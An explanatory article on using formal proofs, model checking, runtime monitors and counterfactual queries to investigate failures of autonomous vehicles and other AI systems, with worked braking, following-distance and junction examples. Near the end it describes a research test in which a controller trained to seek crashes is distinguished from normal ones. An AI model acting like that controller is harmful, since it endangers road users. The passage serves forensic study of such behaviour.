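# Formal verification and proof as aids to investigating AI failures

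## What is a formal proof, and what does an investigator need to find out?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets a precise written description of how it should behave. Engineers apply it mainly to hardware and software whose failure would be dangerous or expensive, such as processors, railway signalling and the cores of operating systems, and they normally do so before the system enters service. The investigation of an AI failure begins after a system has caused harm, when someone must establish what it did, why, and whether it would have acted differently in other circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use can produce failures which assessments before deployment did not anticipate, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Investigators may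 be able to use proofs that engineers completed before the system failed, or they may prove something about the system afterwards.

### The form of a proof

A formal proof about a system is a derivation, which a computer can check step by step, of a statement of this form:

*If assumptions A1, A2, …, An hold, then the system satisfies specification P.*

The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An assumption is a condition on the world, the hardware or the inputs that the proof relies on but does not establish. Pairing the two is usually called *assumption/guarantee*, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as fundamental to many specifications.

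A simple automatic braking rule makes the pattern concrete. A car approaches an obstacle at speed v, with distance d left between them, and a computer checks both numbers every T seconds. Full braking takes b metres per second off the speed each second, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The rule is:

*If d ≤ v²/(2b) + vT, brake fully until the car stands still. Otherwise hold the speed.*

The specification P is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. The proof starts from a check at which the car still has room to stop, so d > v²/(2b). If the rule does not trigger braking, d must be greater than v²/(2b) + vT. The car covers vT metres before the next check, so it still has room to stop at that check. If the rule does trigger braking, the car stops in v²/(2b) metres, which is less than d. P therefore holds for every speed and every starting distance that leaves room to stop.

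The proof assumes that the sensors report d and v correctly, the brakes deliver b, the obstacle stands still, and the computer never misses a check. In a modern car a neural network may supply d, and proofs about neural networks are much harder to obtain. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 7 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the rule triggers braking at the first check that finds the obstacle within 30.6 metres. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 6, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to that road because the brakes do not deliver the assumed b.

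A proof about the rule may also fail to hold for the machine that runs it. The car runs compiled code on a particular processor, and the proof applies only if the compiler, the runtime software, the hardware and the proof-checking tools all work correctly. Together these are called the trusted base, and developers can shrink it a good deal. The operating-system kernel seL4, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware, has one of the most thorough proofs of any software. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted: the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and a few other items. On some processors the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because a separate tool proves that its output matches the source code.

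Of all the parts of the trusted base, the seL4 developers worry least about the checker. A small separate program can recheck the main proof. A proof certificate is a record that allows such a check without repeating the search for the proof. It would let an investigator confirm a manufacturer's proof without relying on the manufacturer's own tools. The developers advise anyone who doubts the seL4 proof to look at the assumptions first.

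A proof can also show that a system meets the wrong specification. The braking rule satisfies P even if the obstacle is a plastic bag and the car behind fails to stop. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is the right product. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) sets out this distinction, and a formal proof provides only verification.

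### Tests, statistics and safety arguments

Suppose a programmer simplifies the rule by replacing the term vT with a fixed margin of 1.5 metres. The simplified rule still works up to 15 metres per second, because the car never covers more than 1.5 metres between checks, and every test in town traffic succeeds. At 20 metres per second the car covers 2 metres between checks, and the result depends on where the checks happen to fall. The car stops in time in three out of four approaches and collides in the rest.

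Testing runs the system on chosen inputs. One failed test is enough to show that the system doesn't meet its specification, but passing tests cover only the runs that were tried. Testing has the advantage over proof that a test on a real road includes the real brakes and sensors, whose behavior the proof only assumes. Even crude simulations can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that a robot's field test had exposed.

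Statistical evidence estimates a failure rate from a sample of runs. If 3,000 randomly chosen approaches end without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one approach in a thousand fails, provided future approaches come from the same mix. For the simplified rule, a sample from town traffic would give a low failure rate, but that rate would not be evidence of safety on a faster road.

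A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine proofs, test results and expert opinion. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), for example, presents a tool that converts the output of a verification program into parts of such an argument. A computer can check the proofs in a safety case, but people have to judge whether the whole argument is persuasive.

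Proof is the strongest of these kinds of evidence within its assumptions, but it is often the hardest to get. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, which rarely have a mathematical form. One such property is "the object ahead is a pedestrian."

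### Four techniques applied to one rule

**Model checking** explores every state that a model of the system can reach. A state is a full set of values, here the distance, the speed and whether the brakes are on. If a state violates the specification, the tool returns the run that led to it, called a counterexample. For the simplified rule at 20 metres per second, it could return a run in which one check measures the obstacle at 30.2 metres and doesn't trigger the brakes, and the next measures it at 28.2 metres, about 0.4 metres too late. The main difficulty is the number of states. With speeds up to 40 metres per second and distances up to 200 metres, both in steps of 0.1, there are about 1.6 million combinations. A second obstacle with its own distance raises that to 3.2 billion. Specialists call this growth state explosion. Some model checkers also handle chance. *Conservative Perception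 Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies one called PRISM to an emergency braking system that brakes only when a neural network detects the obstacle, so the analysis has to account for missed detections.

**Symbolic execution** runs the program's code with symbols in place of numbers and records which inputs lead down each branch. This produces a logical formula for each path through the program. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such a formula can be made true and gives an example if it can, then searches for values for which the rule does not trigger braking and the next check comes too late. For the simplified rule, it would find v = 20 and d = 30.2. For the original rule, it would report that no such values exist. That result is a proof for one cycle of the program, and the argument given earlier extends it to any number of cycles. Because symbolic execution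 works on the code itself, it can also catch errors that an idealized model leaves out, such as a number too large for the memory reserved for it.

In **interactive theorem proving**, a person states the theorem and guides the argument while software checks each step. The person doesn't need to cap the speeds or round the distances. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a theorem prover on a robot whose obstacles may move at any speed up to V. Braking takes v/b seconds, so the robot must keep an extra Vv/b metres clear. For the car above and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, that adds 4.3 metres. The specification is that the robot never touches an obstacle *while the robot is moving*, so it still holds if someone walks into the stationary robot. The drawback is that the technique takes skill. Luckcuck reports that in a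 similar proof for a ground rover the prover carried out 85 per cent of the steps automatically, but he also warns that the results can be hard to explain to people without a mathematical background, who would include most judges and juries.

A **runtime monitor** checks a stated condition while the system operates and records the result. A monitor that compared the car's actual deceleration with b would have logged the moment on the wet road when the brakes delivered 6 and the proof no longer applied. A monitor proves nothing about other runs, but it tests the proof's assumptions against the actual road, either live or from logs afterwards. Luckcuck describes a vehicle for which engineers first proved, on a model, that it always keeps a safe distance. A monitor then brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the surroundings depart from the model. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining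 Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same combination to self-driving software. A monitor relies only on the system's own sensors, so if they miss an obstacle, the monitor will usually miss it too.

### The investigator's questions

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The case shows what an investigator has to find out and how much of that a proof could establish.

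To find out what happened, an investigator needs a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's inputs, internal states and decisions. In Tempe the trace showed that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A proof cannot supply facts like these; at most it can show that a given program could not have produced a given record.

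*Why did it happen?* The program's logic was part of the cause. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not predict her path. When it recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear of false alarms. Proof suits claims about the program's logic. For example, an investigator could try to prove that the software never starts emergency braking within that second, whatever the input. But the NTSB also found that the operator had been looking down towards her phone and that Uber supervised its operators poorly, and no proof about the software could establish either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers a similarly wide range of causes for failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These causes are found in the system's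 design, in its surroundings, and in errors of observation, understanding or decision during the task.

*Would it have happened otherwise?* This is a counterfactual query. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a system *might* have done, which a single example can establish, from what it *would* have done, which must hold in every case the question covers. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed if Uber's system had not switched it off. In the simulation, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. So Volvo's system might have prevented the collision, but the three failures disprove the claim that it would have done so in every variation. A proof could have covered a whole range of walking speeds and angles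 instead of 20 variations. It would still have needed an assumption about the sensors, as did Volvo's simulation, which assumed that they worked ideally.

*Could it recur?* After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object is reclassified, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make the impact less severe. A proof could establish that the new version does this on every input. Investigators would still have to measure how often the sensors fail.

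Proof can contribute only facts to the question of who is responsible for a failure. The procedural rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (2022) direct it to determine facts and probable causes and to recommend improvements, and they exclude investigations to determine liability or blame. Aviation rules make the same division. The article *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents* in a British order makes prevention the sole objective. So does Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Courts and legislators decide liability. In the view of Judson and colleagues, even if an investigator could show that a program behaved as if it meant to cause a crash, what should follow for the people who released it would remain a policy question.

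### Certification and investigation

Certification, the approval of a system before use, concerns all its future runs. A single counterexample within the assumptions disproves the claim that the system always meets its specification. Judson and colleagues give several reasons why proofs covering all runs are often missing for decision-making software. No general method can settle such questions for every program, a proof may require too much computation, and writing the specification may require resolving disputes over law and policy.

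An investigation starts from one finished run. If the car with the simplified rule has crashed, the log contains the speed (20) and the distances at the last two checks (30.2 and 28.2). Filling in those numbers leaves almost nothing to search, so the investigator then frees one value at a time. With the speed fixed and the distance free, a solver would show that the car crashes whenever a check falls between 30.07 and 30.57 metres. With the speed also free but capped at 15, it would find no crash. The investigator has then used two queries to tie the failure to higher speeds and the unlucky timing of a check, without having to specify good driving in general.

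A certifier also has to judge whether brakes and sensors will perform as assumed on roads the car has not yet travelled, while an investigator can check whether they did on one particular evening, if the records exist. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues list the records developers and operators would need to keep: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

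## How does a proof made before a failure narrow the search afterwards?

Engineers sometimes prove before deployment that a particular failure cannot happen, and it happens anyway. As with the braking rule on the wet road, the theorem is still true, so at least one of its assumptions must have been false on the day. An investigator can list the assumptions and check each one against the records of the event.

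### The elimination argument

Consider four statements about a system and an event:

- *Theorem:* if assumptions A1, A2, …, An hold, every run of the program satisfies specification P.
- *Assumptions:* A1, A2, …, An held during the event.
- *Trusted base:* every part of it worked correctly, so whatever is true of the program is also true of the machine that ran it.
- *Version:* the machine ran the program that the engineers had proved, with the same settings.

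The system satisfied P if the theorem is true, its assumptions held, the trusted base worked, and the deployed system was the one that the engineers verified. If the records show that the system violated P, at least one of these four conditions was false. A machine has checked the theorem, so doubting the theorem means doubting the checker, which belongs to the trusted base. That leaves one or more of the other three conditions as the explanation.

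The argument applies only when the system violated P. If someone was harmed while the system satisfied P, the specification did not cover the hazard, and the investigator has to ask how P was chosen.

Investigators can't choose between the three explanations by logic alone, so they need records. The software version is usually the easiest to check, because an investigator can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the proved software. A fault in the compiler or the processor is harder to exclude, since it may leave no entry in any log. Assumptions about brakes and other road users concern physical quantities, many of which a car may record anyway. All of this depends on the log being accurate, which the investigator has to establish separately.

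### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a formal model of safe driving that turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into inequalities about distance, speed and braking. By 2019 it was running in a test fleet of fully automated cars (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. Nobody can prove that a car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it.

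For a car that follows another in a single lane, the minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula describes the worst case that the model allows:

- The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the model allows for it, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres.
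- The rear car needs ρ seconds to respond. It may still be accelerating at a during that time, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a.
- The rear car then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking that the model allows for it, and needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) metres to stop.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it responds and 55.1 m while it brakes, and the front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 40.4 m.

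The proof that this gap is enough uses induction over time. While the gap exceeds the minimum, the cars are not touching. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rule requires the rear car to respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula covers this manoeuvre, so the cars do not collide during it, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks.

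Specification P requires that the rear car never hit the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, "the inductive proof breaks". Setting b_max very high would make that assumption more likely to hold, but at the extreme the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example, the gap would grow from 40.4 to 65.4 m. They want regulators to set the values.

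### Reading the log of a crash

Suppose the front car brakes hard and the rear car runs into it. The rear car's log contains these entries:

| Condition | The proof assumes | The log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the front car brakes | at least 40.4 m | 45 m |
| Response time | at most 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Rear car's acceleration while responding | at most 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Front car's braking | at most 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
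| Rear car's braking | at least 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

The car followed the rule, since its 45 m gap was longer than the 40.4 m minimum. But its worn brakes delivered only 3 m/s², and with that value the formula gives a minimum gap of 58.8 m. The car hit the stationary car in front at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h.

An investigator could have worked out the false assumption without the last row. The first four conditions held, so if the proved software ran on working hardware and the proof has no other conditions, the theorem implies that the car braked at less than 4 m/s², as the last row confirms.

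Because the proof rules out a crash in which all five conditions held, investigators don't have to search the distance rule for combinations of speeds and gaps that it handles badly. Braking at 4 m/s², the car would have stopped 4.6 m short of the one in front. Solving the formula for the braking rate shows that anything above about 3.7 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the crash.

A recorded deceleration of 3 m/s² could still mean either that the software commanded full braking and the brakes failed to deliver it, or that the software commanded too little. The log therefore has to contain the braking command as well as the deceleration. If the command was too weak, the running program departed from the proved rule, which suggests that the wrong version was running or that the trusted base had a fault.

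If the command was for full braking, the next question is whether the brakes or the road was at fault. The front car managed 8 m/s² on the same stretch, which suggests that the road was not slippery. Koopman and colleagues warn against relying on this, because in snow a front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the car behind slides on ice beside it. They also list overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and a damaged actuator as causes of weaker braking. To find the fault, someone has to take the wheels off and inspect the brakes. The proof led the investigator to the brakes, but it does not show why they were worn or why the last service missed the wear.

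Two assumptions can fail together. Suppose the rear car's brakes deliver 3.8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², both outside the proof's assumptions. The rear car would have needed a gap of 43.3 m if only its own brakes had been weak, and 43.2 m if only the front car had braked too hard. Either would have fitted within the actual gap of 45 m, but together they require 46.1 m, and the cars collide. An investigator who stopped at the first false assumption would have blamed the brakes and missed that the crash would also have been avoided if the front car had braked within its assumed limit.

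Conversely, if the rear car's brakes deliver 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², either deviation alone is enough for a crash, so correcting only one would not prevent it. The investigator should therefore restore the assumed values one at a time and then in combination. Which deviation counts as the cause depends on the definition of cause.

The logs may not cover every assumption in the proof. If the recorder had stored neither car's deceleration, the investigator could still use the proof to rule out the gap, the response time and the acceleration. That would leave weak brakes on the rear car or an unusually hard stop by the front car, and the investigator would have to check tyre marks, brake pads and the other car's recorder.

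**Unwritten assumptions** are harder to deal with, and RSS has several. The formula above leaves out hills, curves and tyre grip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes how the model measures positions relative to the lane and so ignores the road's geometry. But gravity works against the brakes on a downhill stretch, and tyres use part of their grip to turn in a bend. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, restricts its two-car scenario with an assumption it nicknames "no comet" and notes that no RSS principle states it. Koopman and colleagues give other examples. A boulder may fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could, or the lead car may slide backwards down an icy hill into the car behind.

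They also found that the distance formula assumes the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, a condition that appears halfway through the original proof but not in the statement of the result. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The corrected formula gives 1.9 m, because the rear car is still closing in while it responds and for 0.75 seconds afterwards.

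The original proof was written for human readers. A theorem prover rejects any step that relies on an unstated condition, so a machine-checked proof would have forced someone to write this one down. Machine checking cannot force anyone to state a condition built into the model, such as that the road is flat. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that a safety proof about a model applies to the physical system only as far as the model is adequate.

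The elimination argument still holds despite this objection, but it becomes less specific. If every listed assumption held, the right version was running and the investigator finds no sign of a hardware or compiler fault, the crash is evidence that the list is incomplete, and the investigator knows to look at what the model left out.

Harm can also occur when P holds. Suppose the brakes work and the rear vehicle is an automated shuttle bus. It stops 4.6 m short of the car in front, but a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist. The bus met the specification, which covers only collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* acknowledges that the braking RSS prescribes can be "quite harsh".

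### Monitors that test the assumptions

Designers could avoid false assumptions by assuming the worst about everything, but their cars would then have to leave impractically long gaps on dry roads. Koopman and colleagues calculated that the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car can brake, and is longest when the rear car is on ice. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits on braking and its own proof, and letting the car switch between them as conditions change. It is then uncertain whether the car selected the right region, but an investigator could check this easily by comparing a log entry such as "dry and flat" with the conditions at the time.

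Someone still has to decide which conditions to monitor, and it is easy to leave one out. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the conditions from the verified model. In its running example, a controller sets the flow f into or out of a water tank at least once every ε seconds, and the specification is that the water level x stays between zero and a maximum m. The proof covers every controller that never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε. If the tank holds 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller acts at least once every 10 seconds, it may choose at most 0.5 litres per second.

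The actual control software may be far more complicated than the model, and nobody needs to verify it. ModelPlex generates three monitors instead:

- The *controller monitor* checks each decision. A flow of 0.8 litres per second would violate the limit, and a safe default action would replace it.
- The *model monitor* compares successive measurements. If the controller chose 0.5 litres per second and the tank went from 95 to 101 litres in 10 seconds, the model cannot explain the change.
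- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the current decision would stay safe until the next one even if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount.

The alarms correspond to different branches of the elimination argument. A controller alarm means that the running software did something the verified controller would not have done. A model alarm without a controller alarm points to the physical world or the sensors. However, the alarm doesn't show the exact cause of a mismatch, which Mitsch and Platzer say could be unexpected behaviour of the environment, sensor error or use outside the intended conditions.

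A monitor on the proof's assumptions may raise the alarm long before the tank overflows. If we monitor only the specification, the alarm comes when the tank overflows, which is too late to prevent anything and would give an investigator no new information.

ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to construct the monitors and prove them correct, meaning that the safety proof applies to any run in which they raise no alarm. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to models of the tank, cruise control, speed limiting, European train control and a ground robot. The original safety proofs ranged from 38 steps for the tank to 3,350 for the robot.

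In the braking example, a monitor would check that the speed falls by at least 4 m/s for each second of full braking. After a tenth of a second, the worn brakes have slowed the car from 21 to 20.7 m/s, while the model allows at most 20.6. That difference is too small to detect with a speed sensor that has an error of 0.1 m/s. After a full second, the speed is 18 m/s instead of 17 or less, and the monitor can record a clear violation about three seconds before impact. Every such monitor needs some tolerance for measurement error, but too much can hide a real fault.

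The alarm comes when the car is already braking as hard as it can, so it helps the investigator more than the passengers. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could test their brakes occasionally to check that their braking ability has not changed. These tests would also leave a dated record of the wear.

Monitors check only sampled measurements, so they guarantee nothing about the moments in between unless engineers can bound how far the real system may deviate from the model. Sensors may also miss part of the system's state, a problem that *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses by extending ModelPlex. Monitors are also formulas over real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that it is therefore not obvious how to execute them. Turning the formula into a running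 monitor adds another item to the trusted base.

### Comparing a log with a verified design

Engineers often verify a design and then write the program by hand, so the program may differ from the design. Trace validation checks the program's logs for such differences. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies it to programs that run on several computers at once. TLA+ is a language for describing a design as a state machine, with a set of starting states and permitted steps. The program logs its steps, and a model checker searches the state machine for a run that matches the log. If there is none, the program did something the design does not permit.

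Their main example is a protocol by which several databases agree to complete a transaction. Each database reports when it is prepared, and a manager may order the commit only when all of them have reported. A programmer might simplify this by counting the reports. Suppose there are three databases, A, B and C. A reports, gets no reply for a while and reports again. Then B reports. The counter is now at three, so the manager orders the commit, although C was never ready. The log records a commit after reports from only A and B, but the design also requires one from C. The search for a run of the design that matches the log therefore fails at that step, and the investigator should start reading the code there.

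Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches between the code and its formal description in every system they tried, including two existing implementations of a well-known consensus algorithm and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. They used logs to correct the formal description of Microsoft's framework. Model checking the corrected description then revealed serious safety violations, which they confirmed in the real code with new tests.

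A mismatch is not always a bug. In one program, a computer sent itself a harmless message that the design had forbidden. In other cases, the program did in one step what the design described as two. An investigator who finds a mismatch therefore has to decide whether the program, the design or the logging is at fault.

A match is weaker evidence, especially if the log is sparse. The model checker fills in missing values, which may fit the design but differ from what happened. A log that recorded only the number of steps would match any permitted run of that length. Sparse logs also make the search harder. For the transaction protocol with 16 databases, the model checker examined 91 states when the log was complete. When it contained only event names, one search strategy examined 557,000 states and another did not finish within an hour. Even so, the names alone were enough to expose the counting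 bug in less than a minute.

### Traffic rules that a computer can check

The same kind of comparison works if the specification is the law. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) translates five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into the language of Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. The rules cover avoiding damage, keeping to the right, speed, following distance and brake lights. A program checks them against a trace of positions, speeds, accelerations, lanes and brake lights, which a car's black box could supply. Under the brake-light rule, the lights must be on whenever the acceleration is negative. A time interval contains infinitely many moments, so the program checks only the recorded events, and Rizaldi and Althoff proved that this gives the same answer as checking every moment.

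Rizaldi and Althoff have a legal purpose. They argue that an autonomous vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if one can prove that it always obeyed the traffic rules. This depends heavily on how the rules are translated into formal terms. The convention requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but it gives no number. To calculate one, Rizaldi and Althoff assume that both cars brake at the same moment and equally hard, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Any gap between two cars at the same speed then counts as safe, so the car in the braking example would pass at 1 m as well as at 45 m. The rule against damage, by contrast, is too strict. It forbids any overlap between the car and another vehicle, so a stationary car breaks it when a lorry hits it from behind.

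Two years later, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues added a reaction time and allowed the two cars to brake differently. They proved that the new distance checker reports a gap as safe exactly when no collision can follow under its model of braking. Unlike RSS, this model has the rear car hold its speed while it reacts. With a braking ability of 4 m/s², the checker requires 35 m and passes the car in the example. With the 3 m/s² from the log, it requires 51.7 m and fails the same car. Each result is correct for the braking ability used, and it is a legal question whether a car that cannot detect its worn brakes should be held to 35 m or 51.7 m.

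The 2017 work involved legal scholars and focused on German overtaking rules. One rule requires a driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues translated this as returning if, and only if, there is a safe gap. They tested their checker on a simulated run in which a car at 16.7 m/s overtook one at 11.1 m/s. The run satisfied every rule except this one, because the car did not merge as soon as the gap was large enough. When they weakened the rule to "return only if there is a safe gap", the same run passed. The two results differ because they rest on different readings of "as soon as possible", and more data from the car would not show which reading is correct.

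Formal versions exist for only part of traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalized rules in the literature. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, uses court decisions as well as statutes to make the rules more precise. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) uses Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process.

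A complete set of traffic rules could settle whether a car behaved as required, but an investigator would still have to work out what caused the crash. A post called *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* argues that a car is safe "in a very strong sense" if, given correct sensor data, it does only what RSS allows. But the sensors can report every position and speed correctly while the road is more slippery than the car assumes. Suppose a lorry has tipped over and spilled oil. A car arrives at a legal speed and a safe distance, brakes in time, and slides into the car in front. Both drivers, human or not, kept every rule, so a rule checker finds neither at fault. The causes of the crash still include the oil and whatever tipped the lorry over. On an icy road, they might include a council's failure to spread salt that morning.

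## Can an investigator question a program's logic after the event?

The elimination argument requires a theorem about the program, and a rule checker requires the law in formal terms. For most decision-making software, investigators have neither, but they may be able to obtain the code and a log. Judson and colleagues designed a method for this situation and a tool, soid, that implements it. Nobody has to specify in advance how the program should behave. An investigator asks what the program did, or what it would have done in other circumstances, and a solver proves the answer. As in the cross-examination of a witness, each question can build on earlier answers.

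### From a log entry to a proved fact

Judson and colleagues call the procedure a CLEAR loop, for counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement. One round has six steps:

1. The investigator finds the critical moment in the log, such as the moment when a car released its brakes.
2. The program's inputs at that moment become constraints, for example *position = 1.376 and signal = right*.
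3. The investigator relaxes some of the constraints, perhaps by allowing any signal, and names a behaviour to ask about, such as moving off.
4. A symbolic execution engine runs the code under these constraints and produces a formula for each path that is still possible.
5. An SMT solver combines the formulas and answers the question.
6. The answer joins a set of proved facts about the program, and the investigator asks another question or stops.

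Take a car with a very simple rule for entering a junction:

*If the other car is signalling right or is more than 20 metres away, go. Otherwise wait.*

Suppose the log shows that the other car was 8 metres away and signalling right, and that the car under investigation went. The investigator keeps the distance at 8 metres and lets the signal be right, left or off. This leaves two paths through the code, one in which the signal is right and the car goes, and one in which the signal is left or off and the car waits. The path for a distant car is excluded because the distance is fixed at 8 metres. If the investigator asks whether the car would have gone whatever the signal, the solver returns a counterexample in which the signal is off and the car waits. The investigator might then fix the signal at off and ask whether the car would go at every distance above 15 metres. The solver would find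 a distance at which the car waits, such as 18 metres.

### "Did", "might" and "would"

To write these questions as formulas, let F describe the logged inputs exactly and let S describe the relaxed scenario. L is the logic that symbolic execution extracted from the program, and B is the behaviour in question. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

| Query | Question | Formula | Answer is yes if the formula is true for |
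|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Did the program do B? | F ∧ L → B | all values |
| Might | Is there another scenario in S in which it does B? | S ∧ ¬F ∧ L ∧ B | at least one set of values |
| Would | Does it do B in every other scenario in S? | S ∧ ¬F ∧ L → B | all values |

The term ¬F removes the actual event from the scenarios. In the junction example, the car would have waited with any other signal, so the answer to "would it have waited?" is yes. Without ¬F, the answer would be no, because S would still include the signal that made the car go.

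A car would always have gone if and only if there is no scenario in which it might have waited. If there is such a scenario, the solver returns it, and the investigator can use it to frame the next question. A "would" query can also be true merely because no scenario fits its assumptions. If the investigator forgets to relax anything, no scenario satisfies S ∧ ¬F, so the formula is true for any behaviour. Asking the matching "might" query exposes the mistake, because the solver finds no example of the behaviour.

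Judson and colleagues restrict counterfactual queries by keeping the history before the critical moment unchanged and holding the program's surroundings fixed after it, while the program reaches its decision. The method therefore needs no model of traffic or other drivers, but its answers cover only what the program would have decided. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash to find out whether the car would have hit the woman, and soid cannot answer that question.

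### Three cars that make the same move

The main test is a simulated crash at a junction. The other car has the right of way and signals a right turn. The car under investigation enters the junction, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The car under investigation is at fault because it lacked the right of way, but how serious its fault is may depend on why it moved. Judson and colleagues consider three possibilities. A *standard* car relied on the signal, as many human drivers would. An *impatient* car was indifferent to the risk. A *pathological* car was looking for a chance to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. They point out that the standard and pathological cars could come with the same verbal explanation, that moving off seemed unlikely to cause a crash.

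Two counterfactual questions should separate the three:

| Car | Could a different signal have kept it still? | If it had arrived first and the other car had signalled no turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

Only the standard car's decision depended on the signal. When the junction ahead is empty, the impatient car drives through, while the pathological car waits to lure the other car into its path. If the answer to the first question is yes, the investigator can skip the second.

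To test this, Judson and colleagues trained three controllers by Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. The standard controller earned rewards for speed and heavy penalties for crashing, the impatient one earned rewards only for speed, and the pathological one earned large rewards for crashes. All three ran inside the same C program. These are the answers and the average times over ten runs on a workstation:

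| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | yes, 4.2 s | yes, 4.2 s | yes, 4.2 s | 1 |
| With any signal, might it have stayed still? | yes, 7.8 s | no, 7.7 s | no, 7.7 s | 3 |
| With any signal and the other car's position anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, might it have stayed still? | yes, 195 s | no, 139 s | yes, 280 s | 19 |
| With any signal and a third car outside the junction, might it have stayed still? | yes, 16.3 s | no, 16.5 s | no, 16.7 s | 3 |

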